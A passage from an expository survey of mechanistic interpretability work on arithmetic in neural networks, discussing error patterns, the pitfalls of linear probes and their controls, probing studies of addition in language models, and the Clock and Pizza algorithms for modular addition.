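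The overlaps at 12 digits are more informative, because with 2,515 different errors among nearly 59 million examples, we would expect far fewer than one overlap by chance. Some sums therefore seem to be hard for several networks. Correct totals and totals with one of the three leading digits changed made up only 4 in every 14 examples but accounted for 80% of the errors. Tests that target these two kinds of example would find such errors sooner, but one of the faulty networks made no errors on either kind.

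The experiments therefore only partly answer the reply. They confirm that real networks have rare faults that differ between networks, but not that training produces anything like the full set of rivals in the proof. Even at 12 digits, 106 of the 150 networks made no errors on the test set, and the worst got about five examples in a million wrong. It would be odd to deny that such a network had learned something general about addition, even though its test results can't show that it adds every pair correctly.

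The theorem also applies only to testers who see nothing but inputs and outputs. Someone who understands a model's weights, which is possible with a five-parameter adder, may be able to prove that the model adds correctly without checking each sum.

### Patterns in the wrong answers

An accuracy score counts the wrong answers but ignores what they were. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, show how much those answers can add. Their task comes from the Collatz problem, in which one repeatedly halves a number *n* if it is even and replaces it with (3*n* + 1)/2 if it is odd. The networks had to compress several of these steps into one. Starting from an odd number, they had to apply the odd rule until the result was even, say *k* times, and then halve it until it was odd again, say *k*′ times. Starting from 7, the odd rule gives 11, 17 and 26, and halving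 gives 13, so *k* is 3 and *k*′ is 1. In general, the answer is

((3/2)^*k* × (*n* + 1) − 1) / 2^*k*′

Charton and Narayanan trained 56 transformers, one for each base from 2 to 57 in which they read and wrote numbers, on about 300 million examples each. Accuracy reached 99.7% in bases 24 and 32, but only 71% in base 27 and 25% in base 3. Accuracy rose in jumps and levelled off at the same values in different bases. Each jump occurred when a network learned to handle new combinations of *k* and *k*′. The base-3 network was right only for odd numbers with *k* = *k*′ = 1, which make up a quarter of all odd numbers.

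The wrong answers were just as orderly. When *k* was 1, the base-27 network was correct for values of *k*′ up to 3. For larger values, it almost always halved only three times. For 21, the odd rule gives 32, and repeated halving then gives 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Stopping after three halvings would produce 4 instead of 1. About three quarters of this network's errors were the right answer multiplied by a small power of two. If we count those as correct, its score rises from 71% to 93%.

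Accuracy therefore understated what the base-27 network had learned. In base 24, the network got every input with *k* of 11 or more wrong, but this barely affected its accuracy because only about one odd number in 1,000 has such a large *k*. Failures on long carries barely affect a score on random sums for the same reason.

We would not expect a network that guessed, or that copied the answers to similar examples, to be wrong by an exact power of two. The errors are good evidence that the networks apply the formula with particular values of *k* and *k*′. They also suggest that the networks have not learned to repeat a step until a condition is met. The networks seem to have learned a list of special cases, each nearly exact, and to use the closest one when an input falls outside the list.

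Charton and Narayanan consider this a full account of the algorithms the networks learned. It predicts nearly all of the networks' answers but explains less about how they compute them. To choose the right case, a network has to recognise the last binary digits of its input. This is difficult in odd bases, and when the researchers trained transformers to convert numbers from odd bases, the transformers failed. The researchers call the networks' success at recognising these digits a mystery.

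Charton's earlier work on greatest common divisors had found a similar pattern, in which three fixed rules explained the networks' errors. As Charton and Narayanan describe it, the networks grouped pairs of numbers by the common divisors they had learned to recognise, and answered with the largest. A network that recognised 2 but not 3 would answer 2 for the pair 12 and 18, whose greatest common divisor is 6.

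The pattern depended on the base in the divisor study but was the same in all bases in the Collatz study. A pattern that changes with the base probably comes partly from the encoding. In base 10, for example, the last digit is enough to tell whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5. A pattern that appears in every base is more likely to come from the task itself.

Regular errors can also mislead. *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (Africa, Kapoor and Sorg, 2025) describes transformers trained to compute *a*^*b* modulo *c*, for *c* up to 100. At one stage, a network answered 19 on all 10,012 test problems whose correct answer was 91, but the set contained only 512 different problems. On a larger set without repeats, the network's most common answer was 1, and it gave 19 mainly for inputs that occurred often, so the repeated problems had partly produced the apparent rule.

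The order in which the network learned different moduli is better evidence that it had found some structure. Its accuracy for the moduli 23, 46, 69 and 92, all multiples of 23, rose together from about 20% to 100%. Africa and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned something mathematically meaningful, although they found no clear grouping of such multiples in its embeddings.

Error patterns could also help test Maltoni and Ferrara's regression hypothesis. Their value hole includes the sum 48 + 80 = 128. A network that added by regression and was slightly off might answer 127, which is close in value but has all eight binary digits wrong. A network that added column by column and lost the carry from the 16s column would answer 96.

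## If a probe finds the answer inside a network, who did the sum?

Maltoni and Ferrara's probe recovered the total from an inner layer of their network. But a probe is also a trained model, and even a linear one can add, so the probe may have computed the total itself rather than found one the network had already computed.

Suppose a network has moved *a* and *b* to the position of the equals sign without adding them, and two of its activations there are 2*a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. For 7 + 5, these are 19 and 2. Two thirds of the first minus one third of the second is 38/3 − 2/3 = 12, and the same weights give *a* + *b* for every other pair. A linear probe trained on enough sums will learn these weights and score 100%. A probe with weights of 5/3 and −1/3 would read 3*a* + 2*b* just as accurately, but nobody would take that as evidence that the network had computed 3*a* + 2*b*.

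If linear probes can read *a* and *b* from the same activations, another linear probe can read any weighted sum of them. When the probes are fitted by least squares, the weights for *a* + *b* are exactly the weights for *a* plus the weights for *b*. A good score on the sum is therefore not evidence that the network added *a* and *b* if probes can also read each number well from the same activations.

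Finding a sum that is easier to decode than its parts would be more informative. A network that has added 7 and 5 and kept only the total holds 12, which could also have come from 4 + 8. Probes for *a* and *b* then make large errors that cancel when their outputs are added. Even so, the addition may come from the architecture, because attention that averages two positions already computes half their sum, as in the five-parameter adder.

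### Carries and answer digits

Carries have the same problem, because a probe that sees only the digits can find them. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls the weighted sum behind a carry the "carry potential". For the carry into the hundreds column of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the potential is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is the whole-number part, 1.

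A digit of the answer is better evidence, because it wraps round at 10. If the activations hold two digits separately and all 100 pairs are equally common, a linear probe can get the answer digit right for at most 75 pairs. The pairs fall into 25 groups of four, such as 1 + 2, 1 + 7, 6 + 2 and 6 + 7, whose answers end in 3, 8, 8 and 3. As on the 12-hour clock, a linear probe can get at most three of the four right. It can reach 75% by treating the answer digits 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 as the totals 5 to 14. A third digit or an incoming carry doesn't raise this limit, because it shifts all four answers in a group by the same amount. If a linear probe reads such a digit with much more than 75% accuracy, something nonlinear must have happened before the probe.

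This protection disappears if the digit never wraps round from 9 to 0. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) probed for the first digit of three-digit answers. That digit is 4 whenever *a* + *b* lies between 400 and 499, so computing it takes only an ordinary sum and some thresholds. In one experiment in *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025), the probe had to tell apart the totals from 500 to 509. Each total has a different last digit, but the range is so narrow that a weighted sum of the operands is enough to separate them.

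### When a weak probe is good evidence

However, if the problem is hard and the probe is weak, the probe can't have done much of the computation. If a linear probe could read the prime factors of an unfamiliar 200-digit number from a network's activations, it would be unreasonable to credit the probe with the factoring.

The reply is right, but "hard" has to mean hard for that probe, given the inputs as the network represents them. Carrying is harder for people than saying whether two bits differ, but easier for a linear probe. The probe must also be unable to rely on stored answers. A linear probe that chooses among ten digits from 4,096 activations has 40,960 weights, enough to memorise a few thousand examples, so only its score on new examples counts.

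When both conditions hold, most of the computation happened in the network before the probe, but this doesn't show whether training contributed to it.

### Why random features matter

Researchers met this problem when linear probes could read the XOR (addition modulo 2) of apparently unrelated features from LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta. One example was the XOR of whether a statement is true and whether it contains the word "banana". A language model has no obvious use for that combination, yet a linear probe can't compute it from two separate features.

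In the debate that followed, some thought that such XORs arise by accident. If a network represents one feature slightly differently when another is present, perhaps because both depend on the same attention heads, a probe can use the difference to recover the XOR. Others suggested that early layers compute many combinations because it isn't yet settled which ones later layers will use. Neither explanation requires a dedicated computation for every XOR, which would be impossible on any large scale. Twenty features have 190 pairwise XORs, and more than a million XORs of two or more features.

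A single untrained unit shows how the accident can happen. Let *a* and *b* be 0 or 1, and suppose that random starting weights produce the unit max(0, 0.8*a* + 0.5*b* − 0.4). Its value is 0 for (0, 0), 0.4 for (1, 0), 0.1 for (0, 1) and 0.9 for (1, 1). If the activations also contain *a* and *b*, a linear probe can compute

XOR = 3*a* + 1.5*b* − 5 × (the unit)

which gives 0, 1, 1 and 0. No one trained the unit, and it isn't an XOR. It only responds to *a* and *b* together a little more strongly than to each of them added up.

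The weight of −5 depends on the size of that extra response, which is 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.4. If that response were only 0.01, the weight would have to be −200, and any noise in the unit would grow 200-fold. One participant in the debate therefore expected accidental features to be much less prominent than the features a network uses, so probes would usually not use them. But if *b* is 0 in all the probe's training examples, *a* and *a* XOR *b* have identical labels, and a probe that relies partly on the XOR may fail once *b* can be 1. Likewise, a probe trained only on sums without carries can't learn to distinguish a column's total from its written digit.

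Random features can do more when the table is small. With 1,024 random features, Zhong and Andreas's output layer did no better than guessing on new sums modulo 199, which have 39,601 possible pairs. Two decimal digits have only 100. In principle, 1,024 random features that mix the two digits are more than enough to distinguish all 100 pairs, and a linear probe could then assign the right digit to each. So a probe on an untrained network might exceed the 75% ceiling, as long as its training examples included every pair.

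### Which control catches which mistake

No single control deals with all of these possibilities. Training the probe on the input embeddings tests whether it can add by itself. The probe should receive the embeddings of all the operands' digits, placed end to end. The first layer at the equals sign isn't a fair baseline, because the embedding of "=" contains nothing about the numbers. Any probe will fail there, and will improve at later layers once attention has brought the operands over, even if the network hasn't added them.

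Probing an untrained network with the same architecture tests whether random features are enough for the probe to find the answer. In the XOR debate, one researcher reran the probes on LLaMA-2-13B after shuffling the weights within each parameter array, which destroys what the model learned in training but keeps the sizes of the weights.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed another check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. A control task keeps the inputs but replaces the labels with arbitrary ones. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word a random label in place of its part of speech and kept that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on such a task only by memorising. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a large nonlinear probe does almost as well on random labels as on real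 ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about what the network has learned.

For arithmetic, giving each pair of digits a random label would not reveal that a probe is doing the addition itself. In the example with 19 and 2, a linear probe would read the sum perfectly and do badly on the random labels, so its selectivity would be high even though the network had added nothing. A better comparison is a function of the same kind that the network's task does not require. For a sum, that could be 3*a* + 2*b*, and for a carry, whether two digits add up to at least 7 instead of 10. If the probe does equally well on both functions, its success on the first is not evidence that the network computed it.

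Withholding operands from the probe's training set has the same limitation. It detects a probe that has learned answers pair by pair, including one that uses random features, but it doesn't detect a probe that adds magnitudes itself, because that probe's weights work for any number.

### What probes of addition have found

Probes can do well by reading something much cruder than a number's value. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2025) used ridge regression to read operands of 2 to 10 digits from three language models. The predictions correlated very highly with the true values from the first layer on. But the probes predicted logarithms, and if the numbers of each length are evenly spread, the number of digits alone explains 99% of the variation in their logarithms. In the first layer, the predictions fell into bands, one for each length. At every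 layer, fewer than half of the predictions came within 1% of the true number. Nonlinear probes were no better, which suggests that linearity did not limit the probes' precision.

Zhu and colleagues also show that a model may not use a number that a probe can decode. At the 3 in 1234, a probe can read the value 123, the number so far. But when they replaced the activations there with those from 9999, the model's answer changed as if the number had become 1294 rather than 9994. Probes could also read the operands at many later tokens where patching had almost no effect.

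Both Yan and Sun et al. draw conclusions from the depth at which probes can read a quantity. Yan probed Llama 3 8B at the last token of the prompt. Probes for the total stayed near chance up to about layer 8, rose sharply around layer 16 and were close to 100% from layer 19. Probes for carries reached the same level at about the same depth. Yan takes this pattern as evidence that the model computes the answer rather than recalling a memorised one, but acknowledges that the evidence is correlational. The pattern could also reflect when exact information about the operands arrives at the last token. Probes could detect from early layers whether the larger operand came first, so some information arrives earlier, but that comparison needs much less precision than distinguishing 507 from 508.

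Sun and colleagues tested this by looking for the operands at a depth where probes could not yet read the sum. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, nonlinear probes at layer 5 recovered each of the six operand digits with 88% to 100% accuracy. Probes for the first digit of the true answer passed 90% only in the deepest layers. If those probes had been doing the addition themselves, they should have succeeded at layer 5, where the operands were already readable.

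This is the most relevant control in any of these studies, though it isn't conclusive. The probes learned from about 560 examples, which may have been enough to learn to find a digit but not to learn to find the operands' digits and add them. Training the same probe directly on the operands' digits would show how many examples it needs to learn addition. Sun and colleagues cautiously conclude that the probes refine partial and noisy information about the result that is already present.

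The question matters because half of the examples were sums that the model got wrong. When a probe gets one of these right, it may have found a correct answer that the model did not use, or it may have computed part of the answer itself.

Yan's strongest evidence comes from the individual digits of the answer, which wrap round from 9 to 0. Probes read all three digits accurately only after about layer 28 of 32. By then the model has nearly finished, and its own output layer, which is also linear, is about to read the answer from the same activations, so the probes confirm little more than that the model answers correctly. A probe for the hundreds digit, trained on addition, also worked on subtraction and multiplication. This is better evidence, because a probe that merely added the operands would have failed on those tasks. The paper gives conflicting figures for this transfer, but even the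 lowest, 60% to 70% for subtraction, is far above the 10% expected by chance.

Wen and colleagues probed the final layer of Qwen3-4B while it added three long numbers. Logistic regression predicted the input carry with 96.8% accuracy and the column's sum modulo 10, before any carry, with 98.6%. A probe could achieve the first result from the separate digits alone. The second is well above the 75% ceiling, so the network must have combined the digits nonlinearly. When they probed each layer, accuracy on the sum modulo 10 stayed near chance until layer 24 and then rose abruptly.

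They believe that the model estimates the carry potential with some noise and rounds it down. The model's errors are better evidence for this than the probe is, because a probe could compute the potential itself. Most errors were off by one, and they clustered where the potential is close to a whole number. The fitted noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, which predicts an error rate of 16% when the potential is 0.05 from a threshold and 2% when it is 0.1 away. A model that looked only one or two columns ahead would also make most of its errors near whole numbers, so the pattern does not prove that the model holds a continuous quantity.

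Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, reports much weaker results for two versions of Olmo 3 7B. At the end of the prompt, linear probes detected carries with 71% to 74% accuracy, compared with 55% to 57% for always guessing the more common answer. Probes for the answer digits scored about 23%, below their baseline of 25%. We would expect roughly these results if the activations held the operands' digits imperfectly and the model had not yet added them.

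It is hard to conclude more because the probes for each version were trained on fewer than 200 problems, and because the prompt called for written reasoning before the answer, so the model didn't need the sum yet. Dalton also moved activations along the carry probe's direction, but this did not make the models favour the answer with the opposite carry. Two other kinds of intervention also failed to control the carry reliably.

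| Study | What the probes read | Checks on the probes |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Operands and the model's answer | Held-out problems, nonlinear probes |
| Yan | Totals, carries, answer digits | Held-out problems, chance level, transfer to other operations |
| Sun and colleagues | First digit of the answer | Held-out problems, operand probes at layer 5 |
| Wen and colleagues | Column sums, carries, answer digits | Held-out problems, balanced classes, comparison of layers |
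| Dalton | Carries, answer digits | Held-out problems, most common answer |

### Four claims instead of one

In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers use probe accuracy to support four separate claims: that a quantity is decodable, that its values form a particular shape in the activations, that the shape belongs to that quantity rather than to a related one, and that the model's output depends on it. They tested each claim on GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, using two-digit addition and multiplication problems that the models answered correctly. They always read the activations at the equals sign.

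The tests cover 108 quantities, such as operands, digits, carries and column sums. A "cell" is one quantity in one model, task and layer, with the activations prepared in one of three ways.

| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability | Do average activations differ between values by more than they do with shuffled labels? | Yes in 89% of 1,620 cells |
| Shape | Does a named shape fit much better than a smooth curve with no repeating part? | A ribbon or torus in all 338 clearest cases |
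| Ownership | Does the shape stand out more once related quantities are gone? | Yes in 253 of 1,330 cells (19%) |
| Causal use | Does removing the shape's directions change the right answer's score by at least 0.5 more than removing random ones? | Yes for 41% of owned and 42% of inherited shapes |

The first test resembles the control task, and it can't detect a probe that does the addition itself. The directions it finds also overlap heavily, and for most pairs of quantities they were closer together than expected by chance. In the second test, the researchers compared six shapes, including a line, a circle and a helix, by how probable each made the activations, adjusting for the shape's flexibility. The winning shape had to make the activations about 150 times as probable as the smooth curve did. It was usually either a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes with the value) or a torus (which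 combines two circles). A ribbon suits a number from 0 to 99 because it can represent both a steady increase and a units digit that repeats.

The ownership test bears most directly on who did the sum. Before running any experiment, Kumar and colleagues listed the quantities related to each of 46 quantities, such as *a* and *b* for *a* + *b*. They then deleted every direction that the first test had linked to the related quantities and fitted the shape again. If the shape's advantage over the smooth curve grew, they called the shape owned, and otherwise inherited.

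Under this rule, the shape in our first example counts as inherited, because the network's activations for the sum consist of a part for *a* and a part for *b*, and deleting those parts leaves nothing. The paper states that, as a general consequence of the rule, a representation that is the sum of its parts' representations is always inherited. For the sum in addition, three of the ten verdicts were "owned".

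However, an inherited verdict doesn't show that the network failed to compute the quantity. The units digit of the answer depends only on the sum of the units column in addition, or on the product of the units digits in multiplication, and both are on the digit's list of related quantities. The average activation for the answer digit 2 is therefore a mixture of the averages for the column sums 2 and 12. Deleting the directions for column sums also deletes the digit's directions, no matter how the network computed the digit. None of the 217 verdicts on answer digits and carries was "owned", but for the units digit at least, that follows from the arithmetic and isn't evidence about the model. A wrapped digit is the best thing to probe for when the probe itself might be doing the addition, so the two tests can give conflicting results.

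The rule is also strict because a shape that loses some of its advantage but still fits well counts as inherited. If the list is incomplete, a shape can look owned when it belongs to an unlisted quantity.

Inherited shapes affected the output about as often as owned ones. This makes sense if the shape for a carry, for example, lies in directions that hold the operands' digits, because removing those directions damages the answer whether or not the model represents a carry. An effect on the output therefore doesn't show what the directions represent, and the model may not use a shape even if it is owned. The threshold for causal use is also fairly easy to pass, because random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space contain very little of the activations' variation.

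Only 46 of the 1,330 cells met all four criteria, which for shape required the strictest grade of evidence. They come from 26 combinations of model, task, layer and quantity, because the same combination can pass under more than one preparation. Of the 46, 29 concern the operands, their digits, or simple functions of them. The other 17 concern intermediate results: column sums, running sums (column sums with the incoming carry) and partial products. Simple functions such as the larger operand or the difference account for 108 of the 253 owned shapes, although the school methods for adding and multiplying need neither of those two quantities.

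One of those 17 is the sum of the two tens digits at layer 20 of GPT-J. Deleting the directions for the two digits removed 70% of the variation the probe had used, but the shape's advantage over the smooth curve nearly doubled on a logarithmic scale. The activations therefore contain something about this sum that the separate digits do not explain. Removing the shape's directions lowered the model's accuracy by 35.5 percentage points.

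## What did researchers find inside small networks that add?

Networks trained only on modular addition are small enough for researchers to work out how the network adds by studying its weights, without training a probe. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this for a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113.

### Addition as rotation

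The transformer places the numbers on a circle and adds them by rotating. With *p* = 7, neighbouring numbers are 360/7, or about 51.4°, apart. To compute 5 + 4, which gives 2, a network using this method takes three steps:

1. It looks up an angle for each number, 257.1° for 5 and 205.7° for 4. It represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle.
2. It adds the angles. Since it has only coordinates to work with, it uses the identities cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*. The angles add up to 462.9°, a full turn plus 102.9°, which is the position of 2.
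3. It scores each answer *c* by the cosine of the difference between the angle of *c* and the angle of the sum. This score is a weighted sum of the two coordinates from step 2.

Only step 2 multiplies a function of *a* by a function of *b*, so it is the only step a linear model can't do.

The network repeats these steps at several frequencies. At frequency *k*, each number's angle is *k* times as large, so consecutive numbers are *k* places apart on the circle. The table gives the scores for 5 + 4.

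| Answer | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only at the right answer, so a single frequency would be enough to rank that answer first. But for *p* = 113, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If we weight these equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 2.59.

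### Evidence that the network uses this method

The transformer had 512 hidden units and trained on 30% of the 12,769 pairs. After about 10,000 rounds of training, it got nearly all the other pairs right.

The first sign of the method was in the embeddings. Only six of 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present in them, and later parts of the network used five of those six. This is weak evidence by itself, since transformers with random inner layers also learned circular embeddings.

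The weights that lead from the hidden units to the answers consist almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along these directions, the cosine or sine of the summed angle explains 93% to 98% of the variation in the hidden activations.

This result avoids the main objection to probes, that the probe itself may have learned to add, because Nanda and colleagues took the directions from the network's own output weights. A weighted sum of separate encodings of *a* and *b* also could not explain any of the variation in these waves, because the waves depend only on the modular sum.

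The formula also fits the network's outputs. The network produces 113 scores for each of 12,769 pairs, about 1.44 million in all, and a sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variation in those scores. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely follow a formula with a single frequency.

Even if a fit is good, the part it leaves unexplained could be producing the right answers, so Nanda and colleagues also changed the network. The loss in the table is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer. Guessing would give a loss of 4.73.

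| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 hidden units with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Replace the outputs with a sum of five cosines | 0.00000005 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the outputs | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the hidden activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network did worse than guessing. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Some of the changes even reduced the loss, but this means little because the network already assigned each of its answers a probability close to 1. The network depends on the parts that the formula describes and works without the rest.

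### When the method appears during training

Nanda and colleagues turned two of these changes into measures they could apply throughout training. They calculated the restricted loss by keeping only the five frequencies in the outputs, and the excluded loss by removing those frequencies and testing the network on its training sums. A memorised table should be spread over all frequencies, so removing five should barely affect it.

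In the first 1,400 rounds, the training loss and the excluded loss both fell, so the network was fitting its training sums without the five frequencies. From then until round 9,400, training and test loss hardly changed, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network was changing how it answered sums it already got right. The test loss dropped suddenly only later, between rounds 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay was removing the rest of the memorised solution.

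The excluded loss is better evidence of learning than the late jump in accuracy, because it shows which mechanism the network's answers on the training data depend on. But researchers can calculate it only after they know which frequencies the finished network uses. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls grokking the controlled setting where such measures have been demonstrated most completely, but notes that researchers typically apply them retroactively. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump in accuracy would come.

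### A shallow network that adds with waves

A network doesn't need attention to add in this way. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gives a formula for the weights of a network with one hidden layer, whose units square their inputs. Each unit has one frequency. If *x*, *y* and *z* are the angles of *a*, *b* and a possible answer *c* at that frequency, the unit computes

(cos(*x* + *φ*) + cos(*y* + *ψ*))²

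and its weight for the answer *c* is cos(*z* + *φ* + *ψ*). The phases *φ* and *ψ* shift the waves and differ from unit to unit.

Squaring produces the product 2 cos(*x* + *φ*) cos(*y* + *ψ*), which contains the wave cos(*x* + *y* + *φ* + *ψ*). Multiplying this wave by the output weight gives ½ cos(*x* + *y* − *z*), plus another wave. The first term contains no phase and is largest at the right answer. Every other term still contains a phase. Gromov chooses the phases at random, so these terms nearly cancel across many units, while the useful ones add up.

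The cancellation can also be exact. Suppose six units share a frequency, with *φ* equal to 0°, 60°, 120°, 180°, 240° and 300°, and *ψ* equal to four times *φ*. The unwanted terms then add to zero, leaving 3 cos(*x* + *y* − *z*). For *p* = 7, 18 such units cover all three frequencies, and the right answer scores 9 while every other answer scores −1.5. Six units with one frequency would be enough to rank the right answer first for any *p*, although the margin would be tiny for large *p*.

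A shallow network can therefore carry out a general procedure for a given modulus. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much such a network depends on its nonlinear step. They trained a network to add modulo 23, with 512 hidden units that replace negative values with zero, and then swapped in other functions without further training. Accuracy stayed at 100% when the units squared their inputs or took absolute values, but fell to 4.1%, about the same as guessing, when they passed their inputs on unchanged.

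### Does training find these weights?

Gromov reports that plain gradient descent and AdamW, a common alternative, both find approximately these weights. In the trained networks, each unit's weights became periodic and its output phase was close to the sum of its input phases. Gromov's networks needed no weight decay, whereas Nanda and colleagues' transformers didn't grok without some form of regularisation.

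The trained networks matched Gromov's formula only approximately. Their weights were noisier, but they needed fewer hidden units than the formula to reach perfect accuracy, because training can adjust the phases to cancel better than random ones. In *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets*, Tian (2024) objects that Gromov's construction assumes infinite width, and builds exact solutions with four or six units per frequency. About 95% of the solutions that gradient descent found with weight decay matched these constructions.

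He and colleagues found another arrangement in a network that must use the same weights for both numbers. With equal phases for *a* and *b*, some unwanted terms don't cancel, and the scores have extra peaks at 2*a* and 2*b*. These are only half as high as the peak at *a* + *b*, so the network still answers correctly. Across the studies, researchers found that trained units mostly specialise in one frequency each, but they disagree about how the units work together.

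There are two kinds of explanation for why waves appear. One concerns which solution is best. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) studies networks that separate the right answer from the others by the widest possible margin for the size of their weights. According to the restatement of its theorem in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), if such a network has at least 4(*p* − 1) squaring units, each unit uses a single frequency and every frequency occurs. The theorem doesn't prove that training reaches the best network.

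The other kind of explanation follows how the network changes during training. He et al. prove that when the starting weights are small, the frequencies in each unit compete as they grow, and the one that starts out larger and with better-aligned phases comes to dominate. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) predicts that networks of squaring units pick up frequencies in steps. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trace the waves to the data. The strongest influences on the weights early in training depend on which numbers and answers occur together, and this pattern of co-occurrence stays the same if we shift the numbers round the circle. Waves are the natural building blocks of such patterns, which may also be why kernel machines that learn their features arrive at a circular structure.

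But waves are not inevitable. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* also describes a network with 2*p*² hidden units that can reproduce any table and whose weights contain a dense mixture of frequencies. For *p* = 113, it would need 25,538 units, 50 times as many as Nanda and colleagues' transformer had.

In *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, Memana (2026) proves that training can also fail to produce a single frequency. In the counterexample, a network's only hidden unit responds to just one sum, 0 + 0, and favours the wrong answers. Training reduces the unit's response until it switches off, after which its weights never change and contain all frequencies equally. In a second counterexample, which Memana developed with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, the unit stays active but memorises one sum. These results disprove the claim that training always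 drives a unit to one frequency. However, a single unit can't learn the addition table, so they are weak evidence about wide networks, where other units can learn the addition.

For some related tasks, a solution exists but training has not found it. Gromov's networks never got above 1% accuracy on unseen cases of *a*³ + *ab*² + *b* modulo 97, even when trained on 90% of the table. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) describes networks built by hand for such formulas from wave-based parts, some that multiply and others that add.

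### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the method that Nanda and colleagues described the Clock, and argue that similar networks often use a different method, the Pizza. A Pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between *a* and *b*.

On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 3, 0 + 4 and 7 + 9 all give 4. For each pair, the midpoint between the two numbers on the clock face lies on the line through 2 o'clock and 8 o'clock. Each answer has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

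The midpoint is an average, which a linear layer can compute. The network then needs a nonlinear step to treat opposite ends of a line alike. Absolute values, which ordinary hidden units can compute easily, are enough because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. The Clock has to multiply, and Zhong and colleagues attribute the multiplication to attention.

Unlike the Clock, the Pizza cannot distinguish between answers on a single circle when *a* and *b* are opposite each other, because their midpoint is then the centre, which lies on every line. For example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers but the same midpoint. At each frequency, the Pizza's score is the Clock's score multiplied by |cos((*x* − *y*)/2)|, where *x* and *y* are again the angles of *a* and *b*. This factor shrinks to zero as the numbers approach opposite positions. Using several circles helps, because numbers that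 are opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

Zhong and colleagues use two measures to distinguish the methods. Gradient symmetricity compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in the embeddings of *a* and *b*. A midpoint responds to both in the same way, so gradient symmetricity should be close to 100% for a Pizza. Distance irrelevance is low when the right answer's score depends mainly on the difference between *a* and *b*, as it does for a Pizza. The table compares two transformers trained with *p* = 59.

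| | Fixed, equal attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |
| Method, according to Zhong and colleagues | Pizza | Clock |

The scores of the network with equal attention support this reading. When the researchers kept only one circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in those scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. They also trained transformers with mixtures of equal and learned attention. As the share of learned attention rose, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch.

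### Are they the same algorithm?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem splits a problem with a composite modulus into smaller ones. For example, to find 7 + 9 modulo 12, we can divide the sum by 3 and by 4, which leaves remainders of 1 and 0. The answer is 4, the only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders.

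A hidden unit can detect such a remainder. At frequency 4 on a 12-hour clock, a cosine is positive for 0, 3, 6 and 9 and negative for the rest. A prime modulus has no smaller factors except 1, but a cosine still picks out a group of numbers. With *p* = 7 and frequency 3, it is positive for 0, 2 and 5, which are neighbours on that frequency's circle. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. On their account, each frequency favours a group of numbers that contains the answer, and the network combines these groups to find it.

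McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a clear margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For *p* = 113, their theorem guarantees that at least half the time, four random frequencies will give the right answer a lead of more than 10% of its score. This fits the small number of frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. But networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs use nearly every frequency. Adding a trainable embedding or another layer greatly reduces the number, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

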